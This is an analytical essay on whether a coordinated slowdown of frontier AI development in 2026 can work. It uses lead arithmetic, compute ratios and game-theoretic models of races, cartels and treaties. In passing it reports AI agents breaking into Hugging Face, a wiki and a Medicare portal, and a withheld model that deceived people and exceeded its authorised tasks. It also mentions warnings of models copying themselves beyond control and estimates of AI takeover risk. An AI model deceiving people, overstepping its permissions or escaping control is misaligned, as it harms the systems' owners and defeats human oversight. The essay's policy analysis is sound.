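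### Spending a three-month lead

Suppose, for example, that the participants in a slowdown are three months ahead of outside developers, and that everyone has been making one month's progress per month. The participants drop to half speed while the outsiders carry on as before. The outsiders gain half a month on them every month and catch up after six months. By then the participants have made three months' progress instead of six. If they return to full speed at that point, everything they build afterward arrives three months later than it would have without the slowdown.

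More generally, let the lead be L months, let the participants slow to a fraction r of their old pace, and let the outsiders move at s, measured against the same old pace. The gap closes by s − r each month, so the lead is gone after

L / (s − r) months.

In each of those months the participants fall 1 − r behind their old schedule. Multiplying the two gives the total delay by the time the outsiders draw level:

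delay = L(1 − r) / (s − r)

If the outsiders keep their old pace, s is 1, the two brackets cancel, and the delay equals L, however much the participants slow down. For example, a three-month lead lasts three months if the participants stop altogether and thirty months if they slow by a tenth, but the delay is three months in both cases.

The outsiders may be unable to keep their old pace, however, because some of their progress comes from the leaders, through distillation and in other ways. Call that share d. When the participants slow to r, this share of the outsiders' progress slows to r as well, while the rest continues, so s = (1 − d) + dr. Putting that into the formula gives

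delay = L / (1 − d)

and r has dropped out again. If d is 0.5 and the participants go at half speed, the outsiders go at three-quarters speed. They gain only a quarter of a month each month and need a year to draw level, by which time the participants are six months behind their old schedule.

The table gives the delay in months for different leads and degrees of dependence.

| Lead | d = 0 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.75 |
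|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| 9 months | 9 | 12 | 18 | 36 |

Nobody has measured d. *America First*, an essay written soon after the July staff statement, asks for this statistic, which is how much of any model from outside the United States derives from the public abilities of American models. The essay suggests that if the share is large, the United States could slow AI development worldwide nearly as well by acting alone as by treaty, and much faster. It acknowledges that this is speculation.

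*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the forecasters at AI Futures Project, estimates that America's raw lead is four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted, because so much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. That would put d in the formula between a third and two thirds. These figures are rough, informed guesses, but they do address the right quantity.

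The formula makes several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that both paces hold steady, but AI that helps to build AI would make them rise. It also assumes that the outsiders lose the benefit of the leaders' work as soon as the leaders slow down. They could go on learning from models already on sale, so with a three-month lead and d at 0.5, the true delay might be nearer three months than six. Finally, it assumes that all the participants stop slowing at parity and recover their old pace at once. If they would rather resume while still a month ahead, they can give up only two months of their lead instead of three.

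They would also have to know when their rivals would catch up. Two estimates of how far one DeepSeek model trailed American models differed by about six months, which is twice the lead in the example. A developer that tries to use all of its lead could easily find out that its rivals had caught up some time earlier.

### What the current proposals would delay

A slowdown that lasts a given number of weeks may delay dangerous AI by far less than that. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes two measures that Anthropic adopted for itself in November. The company will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help improve the next one. It is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks.

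The six-week delay to pretraining matters less than the 14-day wait. Lifland (2026) ran both through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The pretraining delay put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the company can begin the postponed run with better methods. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would put off the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

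Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If the outsiders were independent of the leaders, this rule alone could use up a three-month lead before white-collar work was automated.

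People disagree about how much delay would be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to the table, gaining a year requires a six-month lead and outsiders who depend on the leaders for half their progress, or an equally favourable combination. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. He thinks the American lead is far shorter than that, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that America is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

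A one-year delay could still be worthwhile. AI Futures Project supposes, for illustration, that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI irreversibly taking over, and that good regulation could cut this to about 40% without letting China get ahead. That would be a very large reduction, though the remaining risk would still be unacceptably high, as the group more or less admits.

The group would rather use most of the lead late than early. The risk is greater once AI can do most of the work of AI research, and extra time is also more useful then because researchers have smarter AI to help them with safety. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be good today. They point out that waiting has risks, since the government may change its mind, the dangerous stage may pass before people agree that it has arrived, or someone may steal the lead in the meantime.

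### The nine-to-one advantage in chips

Parrack disagrees with this way of counting because he thinks the few months by which American models are ahead matter less than America's advantage in compute. He puts that advantage at about nine to one and expects it would take China years to close. Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that the United States had 77% of capacity and China 12%, a little over six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one.

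More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once and use more AI researchers. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, research speeds up by less than the increase in compute. He estimates that the American laboratory would do research about 1.9 times faster if the two laboratories' models were equally capable. This is close to the square root of 3.5, and by the same rule a laboratory needs about four times the compute to work twice as fast.

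If Parrack is right, an American laboratory could match its Chinese rival's research speed with under a third of its own compute and put the rest into safety, security and serving customers. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as the rival does and slowly extend its lead, while still keeping a good deal for other uses.

In the formula, this means outsiders working on their own move at about 53% of the participants' full pace. The participants could slow to that pace and keep their lead indefinitely. Slowing to 25% would use up a three-month lead in about eleven months and add about eight months of delay.

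But the outsiders' lag in published scores has been roughly stable since 2024, so in practice s has been close to 1. Parrack's estimate can still be right, because it compares laboratories whose models are equally capable, and a follower has an easier job than a leader. The participants' speed advantage would then appear mainly after the outsiders had caught up. At 1.9 times the outsiders' speed, the participants could rebuild a three-month lead in a little over three months, so losing the lead need not be permanent. But they would have to work at full speed with models more dangerous than today's, which is what they slowed down to avoid.

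Parrack makes another argument that does not depend on research speed. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of them, as workers in the economy or as defenders against attack. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States used only enough to match that, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else. That ratio is right if one American laboratory does the matching, but it would be 15 if three laboratories each matched the Chinese effort separately.

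He also suggests that pacing might slow a laboratory little or not at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. Some of those agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and others got into a non-public portal for Medicare statistics in Australia. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. This is a reasonable argument that pacing sacrifices little speed, but it fits badly with the hope of gaining time. If a paced laboratory reaches dangerous capabilities on the same date as one that rushes and suffers setbacks, pacing has produced no delay, though the laboratory may have better safety practices by then.

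Parrack considers three ways in which the compute argument could fail.

China might pool its chips while American companies could not. The 3.5-fold edge is over a single Chinese laboratory, so if Beijing combined three or four of them, the advantage in research speed would nearly disappear. American companies would need their government's approval to pool their own chips, and they currently lack it even for slowing down together. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that President Trump has shown no interest in pacing, and that some people think he could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Pooling would not change the nine-to-one advantage in the number of AI workers.

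Export controls might fail. *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, compares two scenarios. In the first, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the big American cloud providers. The ratio of compute in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms then falls from seven to one in 2027 to between three and five to one in 2030, depending on how well China's own chipmaking goes. In the second, Washington enforces its controls strictly, and the ratio is twelve to one in 2027 and between five and seventeen to one by 2030.

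Even the worst of these cases leaves America with three times as much compute. But if each laboratory's edge shrank in proportion to the fall from seven to three, it would drop from 3.5 to 1.5. By the square-root rule, its research would then be only about 1.2 times faster, which would do little to offset a serious slowdown. The loss would probably come late in the decade. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, when the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up, partly because the most advanced chips need machines that only one Dutch company has managed to build. A new Commerce Department regulation also closes the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American compute in overseas data centres, according to Rhodium Group.

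The United States might also lose the lead by accident. AI Futures Project replies that it could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That works if somebody notices in time, and outsiders can see unreleased Chinese models no better than unreleased American ones. The compute advantage Parrack describes helps most here, because a country that can move faster than its rival can still catch up if it notices its mistake a little late.

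### Whether second place is dangerous

Many people would not give up any of the lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who was posting that week about the importance of winning. Slowing down could help China whatever Anthropic's motives, so David Sacks's complaint that the company wants rules to suit itself is a separate matter. By the formula, a slowdown does help China if the outsiders are independent, because each month of delay shortens the lead by a month. Whether the delay is still worthwhile depends on how valuable the lead was.

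Some people think America's lead in AI is worth almost everything. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an influential 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, predicted that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would confer a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons. It added that every month of lead also matters for safety, because countries in a tight race abandon caution. In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, one in which America defends its advantage in compute and one in which China catches up. Amodei wrote in September that he agreed with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and gave AI-controlled drones as an example.

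Bauschard replies that this danger is "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he says nobody explains how a better model would lead to military domination. Somebody still has to design the drones, find the minerals, build the factories and train the units that fly them. A lead might matter a great deal if, for example, China could break into American weapons systems and America could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. But a higher place on a general ranking does not show that a country has a specific advantage like this, large and lasting enough to use.

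ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* also questions the assumption in Anthropic's scenarios that when a model reaches a new level in, for example, autonomous targeting, the state that controls it can field that ability very quickly. The newsletter further questions whether transformative AI is as near as Anthropic thinks, since people in the field have been saying for years that it is two years away.

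These critics have the stronger argument about a three-month lead in AI like today's, because armies do not buy, test and learn to use new equipment in three months. Their argument is weaker if AI starts to build its own successors, since systems three months apart could then have vastly different abilities. Rhodium Group treats as fundamental the question of whether full recursive self-improvement would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. If the effects are gradual, democracies would lose little by using up their lead in a slowdown. The lead would matter much more if the effects are sudden, but the frontrunner would then be using it to run the process that Amodei wants to limit.

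Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever state owns them. A large American lead would also bring dangers. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late.

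### Delaying the first arrival anywhere

Amodei worries about a Chinese lead partly because he thinks Chinese projects will run alignment risks that American companies are careful to prevent. These are the risks of building an AI that does not do what its makers intend. This worry has little to do with who is ahead, because an AI that escapes control does its damage whether its maker came first or second.

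Suppose a dangerous capability is twelve months away for the participants at their old pace. Independent outsiders, who are three months behind, will reach it in month fifteen. If the participants slow down until the outsiders catch up and then resume their old pace, both groups will reach it in month fifteen. Slowing for longer would delay only the participants, so they can postpone the capability's first arrival anywhere in the world by at most three months. This limit would hold even if nobody cared about being first. The outsiders' date moves only if they depend on the leaders. With d at 0.5, it would become month eighteen.

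Three months could be valuable if the most likely source of disaster is the participants. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a laboratory with that record could make good use of more time before it builds something stronger. If the most likely source is a careless outsider, the same slowdown achieves much less and has a drawback. A company with a three-month lead in finding security flaws with its model can repair software before others can attack it. If it slows down until others catch up, it loses that head start.

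Safety research could still reach the outsiders in time. Amodei argued in November that other companies can adopt safety methods once someone has published them. AI Futures Project proposes eventually requiring American companies to devote about a quarter of their compute to safety research and to publish the results, along with nearly all of the code. Chinese developers would then reach the dangerous capability in month fifteen, as before, but with better safety methods available if they chose to use them.

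## Whether one developer's refusal undoes the others' restraint

Meta released its Muse Wonder models on 12 October 2026, a month after the laboratory heads called for a slowdown. The next day, Forlini (2026) argued in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that without Meta there might effectively be no slowdown, because a slowdown is "only as effective as its weakest link". She also quoted an X user who thought that one defection would break the strategy, since everyone else would have to speed up or be overtaken.

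Forlini addresses how much danger remains if Meta carries on while the others hold back, while the X user addresses whether the others would keep holding back. Either argument could be right without the other, since the four companies might keep their word but reduce the danger only slightly, or give up even though their restraint was reducing it a great deal.

### Adding up the risk

Safety from an AI disaster is what economists call a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution decides how much everyone gets:

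X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here X is the amount available to all, and x₁ to xₙ are the individual contributions. If each farmer along a coast builds the stretch of sea wall in front of his own land, the lowest stretch determines how well everyone is protected, because the water comes in there. Pumping out a flooded valley follows the summed rule, since every pump helps. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several people look for a cure and one of them finds it.

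Some invented figures show how much depends on the rule. Suppose six developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4%

This is slightly less than the sum of 12%, because more than one developer could cause a disaster. If four of the six halve their own risk to 1%, the total falls to 7.7%. If the other two then race and double their risk to 4%, the total rises to 11.5%, which cancels the reduction the four achieved.

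Under a weakest-link rule, everyone faces the risk posed by the least careful developer. That risk is 2% both before and after the four take more care, so their extra care achieves nothing even if the other two don't react.

| What the six developers do | Summed risk | Weakest-link risk |
|---|---|---|
| All stay at 2% | 11.4% | 2% |
| Five halve their risk, one stays at 2% | 6.8% | 2% |
| Four halve their risk, two stay at 2% | 7.7% | 2% |
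| Four halve their risk, two rise to 3% | 9.6% | 3% |
| Four halve their risk, two rise to 4% | 11.5% | 4% |
| All halve their risk | 5.9% | 1% |

The case where five developers halve their risk and one refuses is the closest to Forlini's picture of Meta standing alone. If risks add up, the five still achieve more than four fifths of the risk reduction they would get if Meta joined them. So her claim fails badly for summed risks, unless the refuser responds by becoming far more dangerous.

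The example also gives all six developers the same risk. If the four had started at 1% each and the other two at 4% each, the total would again have been 11.5%, but halving the risk from the four would only have cut it to 9.7%. Nobody knows how the real risk is divided among developers. The leaders have the most capable models, which makes an accident at one of them more serious, but they may also take more care.

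### Which dangers add up and which do not

Losing control of an AI system is closest to the summed case, because it could happen at any laboratory. Amodei wrote in September that incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in October that models might begin to copy themselves within months, most likely onto devices such as smart ovens and televisions, which have no central off switch. Since one escape from any laboratory might be enough, each laboratory that takes more care removes one of the ways control could be lost, whatever Meta does.

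Deliberate misuse is closer to the weakest-link case. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one sufficiently capable model that will provide it. If four companies refuse and a fifth sells an equally capable model without safeguards, he can use the fifth. The four companies' safeguards still protect people until the fifth company's model is that capable, so how far an outsider lags behind matters more here than its attitude toward safeguards.

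When a dangerous capability first appears anywhere depends on the fastest developer, so the others can delay it only while Meta is behind them. Forlini is most nearly right in this sense, and her article is about Meta reaching the frontier.

Safety research can follow the best-shot rule, since every laboratory can use a method that one of them finds and publishes.

In his Carnegie discussion with Singer, which also considered what pacing would require, Leicht says that if even one major developer defects, "we still face almost as much risk". That is true of misuse once the defector has caught up. For accidents, it would be true only if the defector accounted for most of the risk to begin with, or responded to the others' slowdown by taking much more risk.

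The weakest-link rule also gives people a good reason to cooperate, which its users in this debate tend to miss. Under the summed rule, a developer that refuses restraint keeps its speed and still gets most of the safety that others provide. Under the weakest-link rule, its refusal destroys the whole benefit, including its own share. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in a laboratory and found, as the theory predicts, the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. If AI safety were a weakest-link problem and Zuckerberg believed in the danger, Meta would have a stronger reason to join than it has now. But the players in such experiments know what they stand to lose, whereas Zuckerberg disputes the case for a coordinated slowdown.

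### Races, cartels and treaties

The X user's argument needs different evidence, about what people do when a rival refuses to hold back. Three older economic models are relevant to that question.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

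Suppose that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than seeing a rival win. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain, se/μ, equals the cost, 1/n, so each of them settles on

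s = μ / (en)

or on complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, four teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Six teams choose a third, and the chance is 67%. If the six become friendlier and enmity falls to 0.25, the chance drops to 33%.

So an extra racer makes the others less careful, as the X user says, and better relations make them more careful. When the teams can all see one another's abilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so if the second team closes half the gap, the leader takes half as much care.

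The model assumes that one race has one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when OpenAI had not won the race. The model also assumes that every team is equally hostile to every other, whereas Amodei plainly regards a Chinese victory as worse than one by Hassabis. Each team in the model chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can make its restraint conditional on the others' restraint.

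Cartels are a better parallel for a group that holds back while others don't. *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (d'Aspremont et al., 1983) considers an industry in which some firms cut their output to raise the price, and the rest take the price as given and sell as much as they like. The outsiders earn more than the members because they get the high price without giving up sales. A member may still lose more than it gains by leaving, because when there are only so many firms, its departure makes the cartel smaller and lowers the price. The paper calls a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, and proves that with a finite number of firms at least one stable cartel always exists.

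This counts against the idea that one defection ends the others' restraint. Outsiders can profit from the members' restraint, even greatly, and the members may still do best to continue it. But the model assumes that all the firms are alike and that each outsider is too small to affect the price. Meta, for comparison, plans $145 billion of capital spending on compute in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, according to Forlini. An AI company might also hope to win the whole market permanently, which an outsider in a cartel's market cannot expect to do.

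Barrett (1994) applied the same test of stability to pollution treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. No world government can make a country sign or stay, so a treaty lasts only if each member prefers staying to leaving. In a simple version of the model, six developers choose how much care to take. Each unit of care adds 1 to every developer's payoff, and taking q units lowers the developer's own payoff by q²/2. A developer that considers only its own payoff takes one unit. If k developers agree to maximize their joint payoff, each takes k units.

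With four members and two outsiders, the developers take 18 units of care in total. Each member gives up 8 and is left with 10. If one member leaves, the remaining three cut back to three units each and the total falls to 12. The leaver gives up only 0.5 and keeps 11.5, so it is better off leaving. With three members, each has 7.5, and one that left would also have 7.5, so no member gains by leaving. The agreement therefore settles at three members, however many developers there are. If all six had cooperated, each would have had 18.

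By this reckoning, the founder network of four has one member too many. But the three who stay still do better than they would with no agreement, which would leave each developer with 5.5. Barrett finds more generally that agreements with many members can be stable, but mainly where they achieve little that countries would not have done by themselves.

Barrett's members are identical, know exactly what care is worth and care only about their own returns. The laboratory heads differ in all these respects. Some of them say they fear a disaster for everyone, and if they mean it, they may stay in an agreement that a purely selfish firm would leave. The members in the simple version also aren't racing to get ahead of one another.

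### Models made for this race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three laboratories whose risks add together. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. The hazard it adds falls on all three laboratories, so it counts only a third of that hazard when deciding. Gan sets the numbers so that racing laboratories spend half their compute on this research and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in everything. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way from AI Futures Project as a scenario, and also tests other values. A common rule chosen for the laboratories' joint benefit would cut research to almost nothing, lengthen the 18 months to 69 and lower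 the risk to 6%.

If only one of the three adopts that rule, its rivals cut research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. Gan stresses how small it is, but one developer's restraint still lowers the risk. If the rivals had not reacted, the risk would have fallen to about 61% by the same formula, so their reaction helped slightly.

Gan does not report the case that Forlini describes, but the formula covers it. If two laboratories follow the rule and the third keeps devoting half its compute to research, the risk is about 39%. If the third races as hard as it can, using 95% of its compute for research, the risk is about 45%. Both figures are much higher than 6% and much lower than 75%. This result follows partly from Gan's assumptions that risks add up and that the three laboratories are equally dangerous, so it does not prove that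 the real risks behave this way.

Gan also finds that rivals may speed up when one laboratory holds back. A small step of restraint makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses, where N is the number of laboratories. That multiple is 3 with three laboratories and 24 with six, so the others are more likely to speed up when there are more laboratories. This reaction wiped out the gains in the example of the six developers.

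Meta's refusal makes the problem worse, but in this model a voluntary promise to slow down would fail even if no outsider existed. Once everyone has slowed down, each laboratory can improve its chance of winning the prize by speeding up again, and would do so.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about promises because the two firms in their model can watch each other and respond. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only if the more capable firm goes beyond what safety can handle.

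Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and that safety advances half as fast as the firms can. Keeping pace with safety then raises profits by 5% a year, and the firms give up the other 5%. They do better to pace together if racing carries an effective risk of disaster of at least 5% a year. In general the threshold is

(1 − g)(α − β)

where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Passing the threshold does not guarantee restraint, because each firm can still gain by getting ahead of the other. If the risk is low, self-interested firms race, and if it is high enough they pace. In between, both outcomes are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Personal trust could make the most difference there.

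In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, while the leader may go somewhat beyond what is safe and then waits. This catching up doesn't break any understanding between the firms or add danger, because the danger depends only on the most capable model. On this view, the leaders had no reason to abandon their restraint just because Moonshot was still working at full speed three months behind them. The difficulty comes when a developer like Meta catches up and keeps racing.

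Secrecy weakens the arrangement because a firm that can hide a new ability until it releases the product can build up a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another's abilities, but the teams in their model choose only once. In that case, knowing that a rival is close can only frighten a team into cutting corners. Firms that deal with each other every day can also use that knowledge to check that a promise is being kept. The September plan involves repeated dealings of this kind, which favours openness.

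With only two firms, however, no third developer can refuse to join. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes two identical players and acknowledges that the real race may have more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a mutual pause between states is more stable when the winner's advantage is smaller, and when the states are moderately unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that a leader could pause alone for about 12 months before a follower overtook it, assuming the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up.

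An experiment with people also provides a little evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind, and less likely when they were ahead. These findings come from exploratory analyses, and the participants did not have to answer to shareholders. If laboratories behave similarly, a slowdown that lets outsiders catch up would make the outsiders more careful, but would put pressure on any developer in the slowdown that fell behind to take more risks.

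### What participants did after 12 September

At first, the companies calling for restraint mostly carried on. ChinaTechNews' *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) summarises a *Times of India* article which found that, ten days after the declarations, all of them were still building what they said they feared. The White House science adviser had meanwhile told them they were free to stop if they thought their products dangerous.

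OpenAI then took the clearest step of any participant by dropping the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Customers waited perhaps a month longer for a better model. The delay was a real sacrifice, but a company might well withhold a model that disobeys its users even if nobody had mentioned pacing.

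The other leading laboratories show less sign of slowing. Google released its Gemini 4 models in October, and Artificial Analysis ranked one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, first that month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in early June, Fable 5.1 around the beginning of September and Fable 5.2 by the end of November. The last interval was at most three months, similar to the one before. These dates are a poor guide to decisions made after 12 September because work on the models began well before then. The pretraining delay Anthropic announced in November would probably not affect its releases until 2027.

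Outside inspection made more progress. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements that OpenAI made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. So two companies carried out the part of Amodei's plan that needs nobody else's consent, without waiting for Meta or China.

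### What the outsiders did

Meta is outside the slowdown, but on 29 September it joined the participants in another kind of restraint by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's company and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Zuckerberg spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

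The accord has no penalties and does not limit speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits might still reduce the risk without a speed limit. In Gan's model, if all three laboratories had to devote 25% of their compute to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though they would race harder in response. With a common limit on research as well, the risk would be 4%. By this estimate, Meta's signature helps, but much less than its agreement to slow down would.

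Meta kept releasing products. Its personal assistant, Muse, reached the top of Apple's App Store in September, and Muse Wonder followed in October. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three big companies from other parts of the Chinese tech industry were developing large language models from scratch. Each additional outside developer adds another chance of an accident and another party that would have to agree to a general slowdown.

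Counts of Chinese releases are weaker evidence of a race than they look. In August, IT之家's *70天超10款模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reported that nine Chinese companies had launched ten models since June. The figure came from the *Seoul Economic Daily*, which had not given a full list, so the site compiled its own. That list contains ten models but only eight companies. One of the ten makes videos, and another is an existing DeepSeek model with new post-training. Even so, the list shows that Chinese companies were releasing more than one model a fortnight before any of the September declarations, so a large number of Chinese releases in the autumn would not show that American restraint had caused them.

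### Whether outsiders' releases kept the participants going

Outside competition influenced what the participants sold. Forlini writes that the success of Meta's assistant forced OpenAI to unveil a rival product, Dots, in September. At about the same time, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. A company can evidently compete on products while holding back a model, although each new product gives it a reason to want a stronger model to run it.

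Price is another source of pressure. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI would cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models by 80% and 20%, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned increase for Claude Sonnet 5. Figures in the Chinese article suggest why. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost an average of $0.06 per task in one set of tests, compared with $2.34 for Claude Opus 5, which scored ten points higher. Cheap rivals leave a leading laboratory with less money for research, which might slow it, but they also make it depend more on being visibly better, which pushes it to release models faster. The price cuts came before the September declarations, so they cannot show which effect was stronger afterwards.

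There is little evidence that outsiders forced other developers to release their most capable models. OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before Muse Wonder appeared and released GPT-6.2 Astra after it. That timing is consistent with pressure from Meta, but also with OpenAI having simply fixed the problems. The participants also had closer rivals among themselves. Gemini 4 Carbon led the rankings in October and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, with GPT-6.2 Astra second. A laboratory afraid of being overtaken that autumn had at least as much reason to worry about the other signatories as about Meta or Moonshot.

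This fits Gan's result that a voluntary slowdown can fail even without an outsider. It also gives the participants an excuse, since a company that keeps racing others in the network can blame a developer outside it. The companies have not agreed on what would count as a paced release, and Leicht lists several candidates, including thresholds for a model's abilities and limits on research compute. Without such a standard, an outside observer cannot tell whether a model was held back deliberately or was just late. The evaluators now inside OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to see whether a rival's launch changed a release date, if their work covers that.

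## Meta's case against a coordinated slowdown

Zuckerberg expects superintelligence within a few years and sees losing control of it as one of the risks, but he disagrees with the founder network about the remedy. Amodei wants more time to make AI safe, whereas Zuckerberg wants as many people as possible to have powerful AI, so that nobody can use it to dominate everyone else.

Zuckerberg first made this argument in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), which the *Wall Street Journal* published on 28 July, the day of the staff statement. On 10 August he expanded it into a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. On 15 September, three days after the laboratory heads called for a slowdown, he answered them in a post on X without naming anyone, and he repeated the answer to NBC News later that month.

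His September answer is that laboratories already have a reason to make their models behave, because people will not want AI agents that disobey them. He also argues that the law will make laboratories pay for harm, and that any laboratory that finds a problem can slow down by itself, as he says Meta did. The August essay adds the belief behind these arguments, that concentrated power is the greater danger and wide access is the best protection against it.

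### Customers as a safeguard

*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on the post, in which Zuckerberg wrote that laboratories have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". In August he had gone further, arguing that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests, because people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it works against them.

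This argument has some merit. The model that OpenAI shelved in September had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, a fault that customers would notice and resent. But popularity is poor evidence of safety, because people can keep using a product that harms them, especially when the harm is slow to appear. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram, and in August Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of American states that it had misled consumers about the harm its platforms might do to children, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

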